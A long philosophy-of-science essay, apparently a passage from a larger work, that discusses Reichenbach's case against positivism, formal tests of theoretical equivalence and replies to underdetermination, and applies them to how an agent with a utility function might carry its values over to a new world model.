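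Sober tried to strengthen the second part of the argument by noting that we can act on our experiences, whereas the people in the cube only watch. Suppose they could shine a lamp on a ceiling spot and erase its tail. Its partner should lose its tail too if a law couples the spots, but not if a bird casts them both. But this test works only because the two theories make different predictions once people have lamps. The positivist could repair the theory again by adding that lamplight does not affect the coupling. Copernicus has only his prior probabilities to rely on against a rival that matches the bird theory in every possible experiment.

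### Life insurance

Reichenbach then compared the statement that things in the world will go on as usual until my death and after it with the statement that they will go on as usual until my death and then vanish. Both make the same predictions for every moment of my life, so a positivist who allows only my own experiences as evidence has to say that they mean the same thing. Yet Reichenbach thought the first was far more probable, because the world has carried on after the deaths of many people like me.

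In Reichenbach's account, positivists take offence when they hear this. They insist that they believe the world will outlast them, and point out that they have bought life insurance for their families. They also argue that the two statements differ observably, because if deaths made the world vanish, it would have vanished when other people died. Reichenbach answered that in his second statement only my death makes the world vanish, and everything before it happens as usual. He did not doubt that the positivists were sincere about their families, but he objected that their theory could not justify buying the insurance.

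Suppose that paying an insurance premium lowers a mother's utility by 1 unit, and that she values what the payout would do for her children at 50 units. If she gives probability *s* to the world continuing after her death, the policy has an expected value of 50*s* − 1, so she should buy it if *s* is more than 0.02. A strict positivist cannot assign a value to *s*, because strict positivism treats "the world continues after her death" and "the world ends at her death" as the same statement.

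The calculation works only if the mother's utility function covers what happens to her children after she dies. An egoist who cared only about their own experiences might buy a policy for peace of mind, but it would be worth the same to them under both statements. This is a problem for another rule in Reichenbach's book, that two sentences have the same meaning if they would lead us to the same actions under all possible conditions. If those conditions keep a person's values fixed, the two statements mean different things to the mother and the same thing to the egoist. An agent then can't use the rule to decide which of its values to drop, because those values determine which statements differ in meaning. If the conditions include having any possible values, nearly every distinction is a difference in meaning, because somebody could care about it.

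### Other people's experiences

A positivist can avoid the life-insurance argument by counting everyone's experiences instead of one person's. The mother's children will have experiences after she dies if the world goes on, and none if it vanishes, so the two statements differ in meaning by the positivist's own standard.

Reichenbach replied that positivists had set out to construct the world from their own experience, and that including other people's experiences abandons that project. If they are willing to talk about experiences they can never have, they have no good reason to refuse to talk about unobserved tables and stones. He thought the independent existence of a stone was, if anything, easier to accept than that of another person's impressions. Including other people's experiences also leaves out events before the first people and after the last ones, a difficulty he credited to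 C. I. Lewis. Someone who wants forests to outlast all sentient life could not state that wish in terms of anyone's experiences.

One could go further and include every experience someone might have had at any time or place. Reichenbach suspected that most positivists tacitly did this but excluded experiences that would require a different human body. They would then accept statements about the world after their deaths but reinterpret statements about atoms, because nobody could shrink enough to see one. He saw no good reason for this distinction.

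The wider basis does distinguish James's automaton from a conscious woman, because only the woman has experiences to count. It also distinguishes being fed from being hungry in the sealed room. But a positivist who uses it has to decide whose experiences to include before knowing who has any. Neither the lover watching the sweetheart nor the agent listening at the hatch can find this out. This kind of positivism can accommodate concern for other people only by accepting hidden states, namely other people's minds.

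### When equal probability does not mean equal meaning

Reichenbach relied on probability to give his two statements different meanings. He accepted that we can picture the difference by imagining that we wake up after death and find either the world still there or nothing. But he rejected this kind of imagining as a test of meaning, because he thought it would count too many statements as meaningful, such as those about absolute simultaneity.

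Suppose that a light signal leaves Earth at noon, reflects off a distant mirror and returns at ten past twelve. We can imagine an infinitely fast signal that would settle which moment on Earth was absolutely simultaneous with the reflection. But in Einstein's theory nothing travels faster than light, and clocks carried to the mirror at different speeds disagree when they arrive. Reichenbach took Einstein to hold that no fact of nature makes any moment in those ten minutes a more probable answer than the others. The question therefore has no meaning, unlike questions about what will happen after my death, for which other people's deaths provide evidence.

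This rule would help an agent with a utility function keep its concern for its children and drop any concern for absolute simultaneity, but it fails in a simple case. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a box that nobody can ever open, and the result affects nothing outside. "The coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails" each have probability 1/2 whatever anyone observes. By Reichenbach's definition they have the same meaning, although they contradict each other.

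The sealed room has the same problem. If the agent gives the feeding and reversed models equal probabilities, those probabilities stay equal whatever it hears, so the models would mean the same thing, though they would differ in meaning if it thought one slightly more likely. Whether a person has eaten cannot become a matter of wording just because an agent thinks both answers equally likely.

Against the positivists, Reichenbach needs only half of his definition, that statements with different probabilities on the same evidence differ in meaning. The coin example does not affect that half, but it refutes the other half, that statements with the same probabilities on the same evidence have the same meaning. He relied on this second half to dismiss absolute simultaneity. An agent can therefore defend a distinction it cares about by citing a difference in probability, but it cannot dismiss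 a distinction merely because the probabilities are equal. It would need another reason to drop absolute simultaneity, such as that absolute simultaneity has no place in the structure relativity gives to space and time.

### The egocentric language

The mother's confidence that the world will outlast her depends on the assumption that she is like the people who have already died. Reichenbach examined this assumption by imagining a man who believes that things cease to exist whenever he stops looking at them. The man puts a kettle of cold water on the fire, leaves, and finds it boiling when he returns five minutes later. He says that his look has just produced the kettle in the state it would have reached if he had kept watching. When he turns away from a tree and sees its shadow, he calls it an after-effect of a tree that no longer exists. His laws of nature are complicated, but no observation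 contradicts them. He admits that things survive when other people look away, but concludes that he is an exception.

Reichenbach conceded that probability cannot refute this man. Any inference from other people to him assumes that he resembles them, and he denies it. The mother could likewise accept that the world has survived everyone else's death and still maintain that it will not survive hers. The deaths of others give her a reason to buy insurance only if she assumes that the same laws apply to her.

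Reichenbach argued that the man speaks a different language. When the man says that a thing exists, he means that he observes it, so his claim that things do not exist when he does not observe them is trivially true. In this egocentric language he can report and predict his own observations, but he cannot state that a stone exists while nobody is looking at it. He can get close with a sentence about what he would see if he turned round, or about the shadow he would find if something blocked his view. But that sentence could be false when the stone is there, or true when it is missing. At best, it corresponds to "the stone very probably exists".

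If a man says that only what he observes exists, his decision about life insurance can show whether he is using words differently from other people or holds a different belief. If he only restricts the word "exists" to what he observes, and he cares about his family, he will buy a policy like anyone else, even though his language has no words for his reason. If he really thinks that nothing will exist after he dies, he will not buy one. Defining his terms would resolve the disagreement only in the first case.

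### A choice with consequences

Reichenbach distinguished between two kinds of decision that the facts do not settle. Choosing between miles and kilometres is a convention, because both describe the same distances. Other decisions, which he called volitional bifurcations, lead to systems that are not equivalent. The choice between the egocentric language and the ordinary one is a bifurcation, because one of them can express things that the other cannot. Such a choice is free, but it brings "entailed decisions", further choices that follow from it by logic or the laws of nature. Anyone who adopts the strictly positivist language has to give up any reasonable justification for buying life insurance and for a great many other actions. Reichenbach didn't call that language false, but described these consequences and left people to choose.

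Reichenbach used the birds outside the cube to argue that evidence makes unobserved causes probable, but here he recommends a language because it suits what people do. Neuber concludes that Reichenbach's position was unstable, swinging between scientific realism and a pragmatism on which usefulness decides how we talk. Putnam (2001), in *Hans Reichenbach*, instead reads him as a commonsense realist who rejected only a metaphysical kind of realism. If Putnam is right, the two arguments need not conflict. Choosing a language lets people ask whether there are birds outside the cube, but it does not determine whether there are any, so people still need evidence to find out.

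The argument still does not prove to a determined positivist that the statements differ in meaning. The positivist could say that "birds" and "coupled spots" are two names for one thing, and that Copernicus made a mistake when he gave them different probabilities. Reichenbach answers that the difference in probability makes the meanings different, but this already assumes the wider language. He does show that people who buy insurance for their family's sake rely on the wider language, whatever their theory of meaning. They start from concern for their family and need a language rich enough to express it.

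An agent that changes models can use this point without settling what meaning is. It should keep a language in which it can state what it wants until it has worked out how likely that thing is to exist. If it adopts a narrower language first, it loses the value and can no longer ask whether the thing exists. Keeping the wider language does not commit the agent to believing in everything that language can describe. An agent that cares about the happiness of ghosts can keep the word "ghost" and give ghosts a very low probability. Ghosts will then have little influence on what it does, unless it cares about them enormously.

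Neuber traces how Reichenbach came to treat the remaining assumption, that unobserved things resemble observed ones. In 1938 Reichenbach proposed a postulate that we should use the same causal laws, as far as possible, for observed and unobserved things. By 1951 he described a similar rule as a definition that extends our language to unobserved objects, and he thought people had to adopt it before they could make inductive inferences about those objects. If an agent outside the sealed room adopts the rule, it will expect food to nourish the person inside as it does people elsewhere, and will send it. But if the rule is only a definition, an agent that chose a different one and kept the food would have made no factual mistake, even if someone in the room went hungry.

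## Tests for whether two theories say the same thing, 1970 to 2026

An agent that keeps a language for stating its goal still has to work out how that language relates to the language of its new theory. Reichenbach compared theories only by the evidence for them, so on his account two contradictory statements about a coin in a sealed box could mean the same thing. In the 1970s, Clark Glymour and W. V. O. Quine compared the theories' sentences instead. Both proposed that two theories are equivalent only if each translates into the other without turning truths into falsehoods.

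According to Weatherall, Glymour and Quine wanted a relation between theories stronger than equal predictions. Glymour, who first made his proposal in 1970, was defending scientific realism, the view that theories make true or false claims about unobserved things. On that view, two theories can make the same predictions and still contradict each other, in which case at most one is true. Quine wanted to know which theories with the same predictions are real rivals and which differ only in wording.

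### Electrons and molecules

Quine's best-known example, from his 1975 article *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World*, is a physics textbook with the words "electron" and "molecule" exchanged throughout. In the new book, electrons contain molecules, which contradicts the original. But the two books make the same predictions as long as nobody uses either word to report an observation. Quine regarded them as one theory in two wordings, because a reader can undo the exchange.

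De Haro and Cinti (2026) describe the general test in *Dualities in Physics*. One replaces each predicate of the first theory, such as "is an electron", with an expression in the second theory's vocabulary, then checks whether the result is logically equivalent to the second theory. Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson found serious faults in Quine's technical version of the test and argued that fixing them turns it into Glymour's version.

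Quine never settled what to think about two complete systems of the world that fit all possible evidence but that no reinterpretation can reconcile. Sometimes he called both true, which he named the "ecumenical" position. At other times he took the "sectarian" position that only the system he was using was true, though he allowed the sectarian to switch systems. By 1990 he thought the choice was mostly about how to use the word "true".

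Which model an agent with a utility function believes can affect what it does. The feeding and empty models of the sealed room are irreconcilable in Quine's sense if the empty model cannot express "fed". An agent that believed whichever model it was using would send food on days it used the feeding model and be indifferent on days it used the empty one, without having learned anything in between. If it called both models true, it would still have to decide how much the person who appears in only one of them counts.

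### Definitional equivalence

Glymour made the idea of translation precise with a relation from logic called definitional equivalence. It has four steps:

1. Write each theory as a vocabulary and a set of axioms in that vocabulary.
2. Define each word of the second theory in the vocabulary of the first. A definition is a sentence stating that the new word applies to a thing exactly when some condition in the old vocabulary holds.
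3. Add these definitions to the first theory's axioms. The result is a definitional extension, which has more words but makes no new claims. Then do the same for the second theory, using the vocabulary of the first.
4. Compare the two extended theories, which now share a vocabulary. If exactly the same sentences follow from both, the original theories are definitionally equivalent.

Two theories of the sealed room describe what happens at each step, leaving out the agent's actions for now. One has the words "click" and "fed", and its axiom is that the person is fed at some steps and not at others. The other has "click" and "hungry", and its axiom is that the person is hungry at some steps and not at others. Adding "hungry means not fed" to the first theory and "fed means not hungry" to the second makes each imply everything the other does, so the original theories are definitionally equivalent.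 The definitions also translate the utility function "1 if fed, otherwise 0" into "0 if hungry, otherwise 1".

The one-state theory has only the word "click", which isn't enough to define either of the others. Suppose there are four steps, with clicks at steps 1 and 2 and silence at steps 3 and 4, and the person is fed at steps 1 and 3. If the language has no terms for the order of the steps, swapping steps 1 and 2 leaves the one-state description unchanged. Any condition the theory can express therefore holds at both steps or at neither, but "fed" holds only at step 1.

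A theorem in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language* (2026) turns this into a complete test for finite cases. Two descriptions of the same things are definitionally equivalent exactly when they have the same symmetries, meaning the rearrangements that leave the description unchanged. The one-state description of the four steps has four symmetries: exchange the clicks, exchange the silences, do both, or do neither. Describing who is fed leaves only the symmetry that exchanges neither, and so does describing who is hungry.

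The result changes if the language also records what the agent does. In the feeding model, the person is fed exactly when the agent sends food, so a theory with only the words "click" and "sent" can define "fed" as "the agent sent food". With that definition, it implies everything the feeding theory does about the steps and passes the test, though nothing in it was meant to describe a person. The definition would fail if food sometimes spoiled on the way, because the person would then be hungry at some steps where the agent sent food.

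A theory that Glymour invented in 1977 shows how translation can work in only one direction. It replaces Newton's force with two quantities, "gorce" and "morce", which add up to force. That sum defines force in Glymour's vocabulary, but nobody can define gorce in Newton's, because a force of 10 units could be 7 of gorce and 3 of morce, or 4 and 6. Someone who wanted more gorce in the world could not state that wish after adopting Newton's theory.

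### Points and lines

Barrett and Halvorson thought definitional equivalence too strict because it requires both theories to be about the same collection of things. They proposed a looser test, Morita equivalence, which lets people define new kinds of object as well as new words, for example by treating a pair of old objects as one new object or several old objects as the same.

LeBrun gives an example using two theories of geometry, one about points only and the other about lines only. The point theory represents a line by two distinct points on it. The line theory represents a point by two lines that cross there, and all pairs that cross at the same place count as the same point. The smallest geometry that obeys the axiom of parallels has four points and six lines, one through each pair of points. Twelve pairs of lines cross, three at each point, so someone given only the six lines can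 recover exactly four points.

An agent that wants many points to exist can restate its goal in terms of crossing lines. But an agent that wants as many things as possible to exist counts 4 under the point theory, 6 under the line theory and 10 under a theory that includes both. LeBrun suggests that asking how many things exist makes sense only for a stated kind of thing, and borrows the logician Gottlob Frege's example of a deck of cards, which is one deck, four suits or 52 cards. If Morita equivalence is the right test, a utility function can count people or points, but not "things" in general.

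### Newton's gravity in two forms

Most theories in physics aren't written as axioms in a logical language, so Glymour also stated a condition on their solutions, which are the complete histories a theory allows. If two theories are equivalent, each solution of one should determine a unique solution of the other, and translating a solution into the other theory and back should return the original. He applied this condition to Newton's theory of gravity and its curved-spacetime version.

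Each solution of the flat theory determines one solution of the curved theory with the same masses and paths, but a curved solution does not determine a single flat one. For example, one flat solution might describe the solar system with the Sun at rest, while another describes the whole system accelerating towards a distant star at 5 metres per second squared because of an extra gravitational field that is the same everywhere. The distances between bodies at every moment are the same in both, and both correspond to the same curved solution. Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent.

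Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, objects that this test also separates two forms of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably. One form describes electric and magnetic fields directly, and the other describes a "potential" from which one can calculate them. The fields do not determine a unique potential, but physicists regard all the potentials that give the same fields as different descriptions of one situation.

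Weatherall therefore requires only that translating a solution into the other theory and back give an equivalent solution. He makes this precise with category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them. The objects are a theory's solutions, and an arrow is a way of matching one solution to another that preserves everything real according to the theory. Two theories are categorically equivalent if a translation matches their solutions, up to equivalence, and matches the arrows between any two solutions one-to-one with the arrows between their translations. Weatherall also requires the translation to preserve what people can observe.

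The answer for gravity then depends on whether there is an arrow between the two flat solutions, one in which the Sun is at rest and one in which everything is falling.

| Reading of the flat theory | Glymour's test against the curved theory | Categorical test |
|---|---|---|
| The two solutions are different worlds | Not equivalent | Not equivalent |
| The two solutions are the same world | Not equivalent | Equivalent |

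The first reading is closer to how physicists have traditionally thought of gravity. Weatherall leans towards the second, partly because the first leads to contradictions when matter fills infinite space evenly. In an isolated system, all matter lies within a bounded region and the gravitational field must fade to zero far away. These conditions rule out the uniform extra field, so the theories are equivalent on both tests under both readings.

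If two theories are categorically equivalent, an agent can translate any utility function that gives equal value to solutions joined by an arrow. To value a solution of the new theory, the agent finds an old solution that translates to it, or to an equivalent of it, and copies its value. If two old solutions qualify, their translations are equivalent, so an arrow joins them. The arrows of the two theories correspond, so an arrow also joins the old solutions, which means they already have the same value.

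But an agent that cares whether the solar system is really falling values the two flat solutions differently, so it has to reject the second reading before it can apply the test. Choosing the arrows therefore already decides which differences an agent may care about, and the theorem only shows what follows from that choice.

Categorical equivalence may also be too weak. Laurenz Hudetz pointed out that if one replaced every solution with a featureless dot and copied the arrows, the dots would be categorically equivalent to the original theory. He proposed also requiring that people can reconstruct each solution's internal structure from its translation. *Found in Translation* (2025) makes the related point that when no one can define the terms of one theory in the other, it is unclear what a categorical equivalence shows. Weatherall answers that in a rich enough category, one can recover each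 object's internal structure from the arrows, so the dots are not really featureless.

An agent that adopted the dots could still copy over a number for the value of each whole history, but it could not identify a hungry person within a dot. If it later learned that hunger is worse than it had thought, it would not know which numbers to change. Definitions avoid this problem because they let the agent translate the reasons for a value along with the value.

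### Can matching forms be about different things?

Lawrence Sklar objected to Glymour in 1982 that two theories can have exactly the same form and describe different things. The mathematics of a pollen grain jostled by water molecules also describes share prices. Replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory into the other, but that does not make them equivalent. De Haro (2019), in *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality*, gives another example, an equation that describes either heat spreading through a region or particles diffusing through a fluid.

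Requiring equal predictions rules out these cases, since a thermometer can distinguish heat from particles, but it doesn't help with hidden states. In the earlier example, "fed" came to mean "the agent sent food" in a theory without a person. Morita equivalence would let that theory add the person too, because it allows us to treat any collection of objects as one object. We could then name the collection of all the steps in the history "the person in the room". The enlarged theory predicts the same clicks and has one person, who is fed whenever the agent sends food, but this "person" is only a collection of moments and can't go hungry.

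In 2014 Kevin Coffey concluded from such problems that two theories are equivalent if we interpret them as describing the same things with the same laws, and that mathematical tests matter only when they influence how we interpret the theories. This would explain why philosophers disagree about gravity, since they interpret the flat theory differently. In 2021 Trevor Teitel argued that people can use almost any mathematical object to represent almost anything, so a mapping between two such objects cannot by itself show what either represents.

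Jill North accepts that mathematical tests show something weaker than equivalence. In LeBrun's account, North calls two theories "informationally equivalent" if people can recover the same scientific facts from both. They are still "metaphysically inequivalent" if one gives a more direct picture of reality. This raises the question of whether evidence can favour one over the other. The difference matters to an agent only if its values go beyond the recoverable facts, for example if it cares whether points or lines are more basic.

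Defenders of formal tests reply that they never meant the tests to work alone. Weatherall notes in a review that definitional and categorical equivalence both come with a requirement that the theories make the same predictions, which already involves interpretation. The review adds that interpreting a theory is hard, and that people can use the tests to find out which interpretations are available. Appealing to interpretation also leaves a problem unsolved, because people state interpretations in words and so would still need to know when two interpretations are the same.

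In his 2014 paper, Weatherall thinks that which distinctions make sense depends on the structure of the world, and that our best theories are the best guide to that structure. He therefore rejects the objection that a curved and an uncurved spacetime must be different whatever the mathematics shows. His view gives an agent good reason to doubt whether absolute acceleration matters. It does not apply to the person in the room, because our best theories of people do distinguish being fed from being hungry.

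### Dualities and what they are about

De Haro and Butterfield (2025), in *The Philosophy and Physics of Duality*, study several dozen of the dualities that physicists have found between theories that look very different. In the account De Haro and Cinti take from the book, a duality pairs each state of one theory with a state of the other, one to one, and does the same for their quantities. Paired quantities have equal values in paired states, and paired states evolve into paired states. Each theory also has features of its own outside the common core.

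An internal interpretation takes only this core to describe the world. An external one adds each theory's own features, so the two theories describe different things. De Haro and Cinti say theoretical equivalence requires both a duality and an internal interpretation on which paired states refer to the same state of the same part of the world. They reject Coffey's view that interpretation is enough, because a physical theory consists of a formalism and an interpretation, and both must match.

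The position and momentum forms of quantum mechanics meet both conditions, but the Kramers–Wannier duality, which concerns a flat grid of tiny magnets, does not. It pairs a grid at a high temperature with the same kind of grid at a low one. If *K* and *K*′ are the two grids' values for the strength of the interaction between neighbouring magnets divided by the temperature, then sinh(2*K*) × sinh(2*K*′) = 1. In suitable units, a grid at temperature 3.33 is paired with one at 1.62. Physicists use the pairing to calculate properties of one grid from the other, but an agent that wanted a hot grid and translated its goal through the duality would end up with a cold one.

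T-duality in string theory relates a theory in which one dimension of space is curled up with radius *R* to one in which that radius is 1/*R*, in suitable units. Jeremy Butterfield argues in *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) that the two theories contradict each other because they give that dimension different radii. Dean Rickles thinks such conflicts are illusory and only the shared structure is physically significant. If *R* is 5, an agent that values a large radius gets 5 from one theory and 0.2 from the other. On Rickles's view, the agent's goal was badly stated, and it could instead value the larger of *R* and 1/*R*, which is 5 in both theories.

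If a pair of theories meets both of De Haro and Cinti's conditions, there is only one way to translate a utility function that depends on what the states refer to, because paired states refer to the same thing and so get the same value. But the agent has to know what the states refer to, and it may not know this for hidden states.

### The two quantum pictures

Textbooks treat two "pictures" of quantum mechanics as equivalent. In the Schrödinger picture, the state of a system changes with time and the quantities one can measure stay fixed, while the reverse is true in the Heisenberg picture. Both give the same average result for every measurement.

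Bédard (2026), in *Realism and the Inequivalence of the Two Quantum Pictures*, argues that the Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures are equivalent only as tools for prediction. For a realist, equivalence requires a one-to-one match between the two pictures' descriptions of the world, and Bédard shows that there is none. He takes the Heisenberg description of a system to be its "descriptor", a set of changing matrices from which one can build every measurable quantity. The descriptors of all systems together determine the Schrödinger state, but the match fails because many sets of descriptors give the same state.

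A single qubit, the simplest quantum system, shows this. Suppose it starts in the state "up", and someone either leaves it alone or applies a phase flip, which leaves "up" unchanged and reverses the sign of "down". The Schrödinger state is "up" in both cases. In the Heisenberg picture, two matrices, X and Z, describe the qubit, and the flip changes X to −X but leaves Z unchanged. Measuring X gives an average of 0 either way, so measurements on this qubit don't reveal the difference.

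In 2007, David Wallace and Christopher Timpson proposed that if two descriptors give the same state, they describe the same situation, which removes the extra structure. Physicists treat electromagnetic potentials that give the same fields in this way. David Deutsch replied that people can detect the extra structure by varying the input. If the qubit starts in the right equal superposition of "up" and "down", measuring X gives 1 without the flip and −1 with it. Bédard adds that descriptors explain several quantum effects without any influence at a distance, so discarding them would mean losing that explanation.

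Nobody disputes that many descriptors correspond to one state. But a defender of the Schrödinger picture can reply that the picture also includes the operation that produced the state. Bédard answers that attaching the whole operation to every system would make a local change alter the description of distant systems. His case for inequivalence thus depends on requiring a separate, local description of each system, which the defender could reject. An agent that cares only about the qubit's present state can use either picture, but one that cares whether anybody applied the flip needs descriptors, or a record of the operations as well as the state.

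### More than one translation

Even when two theories pass a test, there may be several ways to translate between them. In one theory of the sealed room without actions, "fed" is true at some steps and false at others. In the other theory, the same holds for "hungry". Defining "hungry" as "not fed" makes the theories equivalent, but so does defining it as "fed", because both definitions satisfy the axioms. A hungry person has utility 0 under the first definition and utility 1 under the second, and the test provides no basis for preferring the first.

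A theory can be translated into itself in more than one way. In empty space, the equations of electromagnetism still hold if one replaces the electric field with the magnetic field, and the magnetic field with the reversed electric field. Weatherall argues in *Structure, Equivalence, and Duality in Electromagnetism* that electromagnetism is in this sense equivalent to itself in a non-trivial way. Suppose an agent values the square of the electric field, and at some point the electric field is 3 and the magnetic field is 1. The value there is 9 before the replacement and 1 after it.

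LeBrun's example of an electrical network has the same difficulty. One theory gives each junction a voltage, and the other gives each wire the difference between the voltages at its ends. If three junctions in a row are at 0, 5 and 9 volts, the wires have differences of 5 and 4. To turn the differences back into voltages, someone has to choose a junction to call zero. Choosing the first puts the middle junction at 5 volts, and choosing the last puts it at −4. Many sets of voltages therefore give the same differences, just as many flat solutions fit one curved solution in Newton's gravity. LeBrun thinks the theories are probably definitionally equivalent, but this holds only after someone has fixed the zero.

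The agent could value only what every translation leaves unchanged, as with the dictionaries for the heated disc. In the network, that means differences in voltage, and in electromagnetism it means quantities such as the sum of the squares of the two fields, which is 10 before and after the exchange. This works for an agent that never had a reason to prefer one field or one zero point for voltage. It fails in the sealed room, because the only utility functions that both dictionaries leave unchanged value being fed and being hungry equally.

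Connecting the theory to other things can rule out some translations. An electric charge at rest responds to an electric field but not to a magnetic one, so once ordinary charges are present, swapping the fields changes the predictions. Adding the agent's actions back to the theories has a similar effect. If both theories include the claim that sending food prevents hunger, only "hungry means not fed" works as a translation, and the agent can carry over its utility function as expected.

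But the same method gives the wrong dictionary for the reversed model. Suppose the agent's full theory also covers people outside the room, and the rival theory differs from it only about the person inside. To make the two equivalent while keeping its actions and observations fixed, the agent has to translate the rival's word "hungry" as "hungry" for everyone outside and "fed" for the person inside. This dictionary passes Glymour's test, but it gives the same word opposite meanings depending on where a person is. An agent that cares about hunger in the ordinary sense therefore has good reason to treat the theories as rivals.

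## Realist replies to underdetermination, 1980 to 2026

According to the argument from underdetermination, nobody ever has grounds to believe one theory and reject its rivals. Its premises are that every theory has rivals with exactly the same observable consequences, and that a theory's observable consequences are the only evidence for it. Scientific realists have disputed both premises. Their replies bear on whether an agent should merge models that make the same predictions or keep them separate, because an agent that treats them as rivals needs a reason to believe one more than the other.

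### Newton's drifting universe

Van Fraassen published the best-known example of rival theories that make the same predictions in *The Scientific Image* in 1980. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background in which every body is either at rest or moving, and he held that the solar system's centre of gravity is at rest in it. Acuña describes in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* how van Fraassen built rivals to this theory by keeping all of Newton's laws but supposing that the centre of gravity moves through absolute space at some constant velocity. Only changes in velocity have observable effects in Newton's physics, so a universe at rest and the same universe drifting steadily look identical. There is one rival for every speed and direction. A realist has to hold that at most one of these theories, including Newton's, is true, but can never find out which.

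Van Fraassen advised agnosticism about unobservable things, but only because he thought we can take full advantage of a theory without believing what it says about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers wrongly think he concluded from underdetermination that we must limit our beliefs to what is observable. His reason does not apply to an agent that values something unobservable, because that agent needs beliefs about it to pursue its goals.

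Suppose a spacecraft can fly towards the Pole Star or away from it, at 5 kilometres per second relative to the Sun, and its pilot wants to cover as much absolute space as possible. If the solar system drifts towards the star at 100 kilometres per second, the spacecraft covers 105 kilometres each second by flying towards the star and 95 by flying away. If the solar system drifts away from the star at the same speed, the numbers swap. A pilot who thinks both drifts equally likely expects to cover 100 kilometres each second either way, and so has no reason to prefer one direction.

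Acuña thinks van Fraassen's example shows a flaw in Newton's theory, not a limit on evidence. No prediction depends on absolute velocity, and physicists can remove it by adopting neo-Newtonian spacetime, in which it makes no sense to ask whether a place today is the same place as one yesterday. Acceleration is still defined. If a rocket is at rest in one unaccelerated frame, and four seconds later is at rest in another that moves at 20 metres per second relative to the first, its average acceleration is 5 metres per second squared. In neo-Newtonian spacetime, all of van Fraassen's rivals become one theory, and the pilot's goal has no counterpart in it.

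The philosopher Kyle Stanford adds that someone who believed the wrong one of van Fraassen's rival theories would still be right about nearly everything. The feeding and reversed models of the sealed room could likewise differ only about one person's meals, but the agent's utility function depends entirely on those meals.

### Better instruments

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin published two replies to the underdetermination argument in 1991. One attacks the premise that every theory has rivals with the same observable consequences. A theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as how a telescope works, and scientists keep changing both their assumptions and their instruments. Two theories that make the same observable predictions this year may make different ones next year. Laudan and Leplin concluded that any claim of empirical equivalence is provisional. They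 imagined discoveries that would make absolute motion detectable. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, call the instrument needed to detect it an "übergyroscope".

Defenders of underdetermination can respond by comparing complete systems of the world, which already include every assumption about instruments. But van Fraassen's quick example does little to show that whole systems have rivals that make the same predictions. Defenders can also say that a theory needs only some rival at each moment, not the same one throughout. Alai (2019), in *The Underdetermination of Theories and Scientific Realism*, adds André Kukla's point that when new evidence favors one of two previously tied theories, one can always construct further theories that fit the new evidence too.

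Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, argues that theories constructed to fit the data so far do not threaten realism. Pierre Duhem showed that one can always patch a theory to fit the data, but Worrall sees no reason to think the patched theory is equally well supported. Empirical equivalence is much more demanding, since the two theories must share every consequence that can be stated in purely observational terms. Worrall thinks such theories must also agree on many claims about unobserved things. He is a structural realist, who thinks science discovers the structure of the world but not the nature of what has that structure. He therefore sees no reason to prefer one of two empirically equivalent theories to the other.

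This probably doesn't oblige the agent outside the sealed room to merge the feeding and reversed models. "The person inside has eaten" contains only words that people apply by looking, so the two models probably aren't equivalent by Worrall's definition. They are equivalent only in the sense that they give the same probabilities to everything this agent can observe.

If an agent's instruments can improve, merging models too early destroys distinctions the agent may need later. Suppose it has merged "fed" and "hungry" into a single state and then acquires a microphone that can pick up a groan through the wall. To use the groan to tell the two apart, the agent would have to rebuild the separate states and work out again how much each is worth.

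### Equal predictions, unequal support

Laudan and Leplin's other reply is that even if two theories always make the same predictions, they need not have equal support. Reichenbach had reached a similar conclusion in 1938 with his birds and shadows, but Laudan and Leplin argued from how scientists use evidence. Some of a theory's consequences are no evidence for it. The hypothesis that regular scripture reading brings on puberty in boys implies that boys who read scripture regularly will reach puberty, and they do, but they would have reached it anyway. Evidence can also support a theory that does not predict it. In an example of Alai's, laboratory measurements support a theory of radioactive decay, and dating fossils with that theory favours one geological theory over another, although neither geological theory predicts the measurements.

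Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that Laudan and Leplin's argument would let any statement support any other. The argument assumed that evidence supports any theory that implies it, and that this support passes to everything else the theory implies. "It is raining" follows from "it is raining and the moon is made of cheese", which also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so rain would be evidence that the moon is made of cheese. The second assumption fails for two fair coins. Learning that the first landed heads raises the probability that both did from 1/4 to 1/2, but the probability that the second landed heads stays at 1/2.

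Alai repairs the rule by letting evidence support only the claims we strictly need to derive that evidence. Read literally, this is too strict, because we can derive that the crows seen so far are black without any claim about other crows. The evidence would then not support any expectation about the next crow.

Support does spread if an agent's prior probabilities connect the claims. Suppose the agent outside the sealed room thinks it equally likely that half of all hatches hide a device that takes meals away and that only 1 in 100 do. The probability of a device behind its own hatch is then about 26%. If it opens five other hatches and finds no device, the probability for its own hatch falls below 3%, although it has learned nothing new from the clicks.

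The agent could learn something here because it was comparing bundles of models that make different predictions about other hatches. If two models make the same predictions about those hatches too, only their prior probabilities can distinguish them. Norton (2003) also notes this limit in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*.

Kukla defended the premise that every theory has rivals by giving recipes for making them. One is to keep a theory's observable consequences but say that the theory itself is false. Another is to suppose that the world obeys the theory when somebody is watching and behaves differently when nobody is. Stanford replies that these are just versions of Descartes's deceiving demon, which threatens everyday beliefs as much as scientific ones. Norton calls the first recipe "gratuitous impoverishment", because it involves using a theory's unobserved parts to work out predictions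 and then denying that those parts exist. He compares it to a geology in which the world began in 4004 BC with its fossils already in place, although the fossils are no better evidence for that date than for a more recent one.

The reversed model resembles Kukla's second recipe, since in it food nourishes people everywhere except the one place nobody can look. But in the reversed model the exception is caused by a device that someone could build. This makes it more plausible than a model that relies on a demon, so the agent should give it some probability.

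John Earman objected in 1993 that Laudan and Leplin never specified a method of induction, and that nobody can judge how serious underdetermination is without one. He argued that Bayesian methods have more trouble with unobservable things than with observable things nobody has seen. He also gave examples from real physics. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart, because light from the parts that differ would never reach the observer. Norton finds such cases contrived and notes that standard cosmological theories are specific enough to settle what lies beyond our view.

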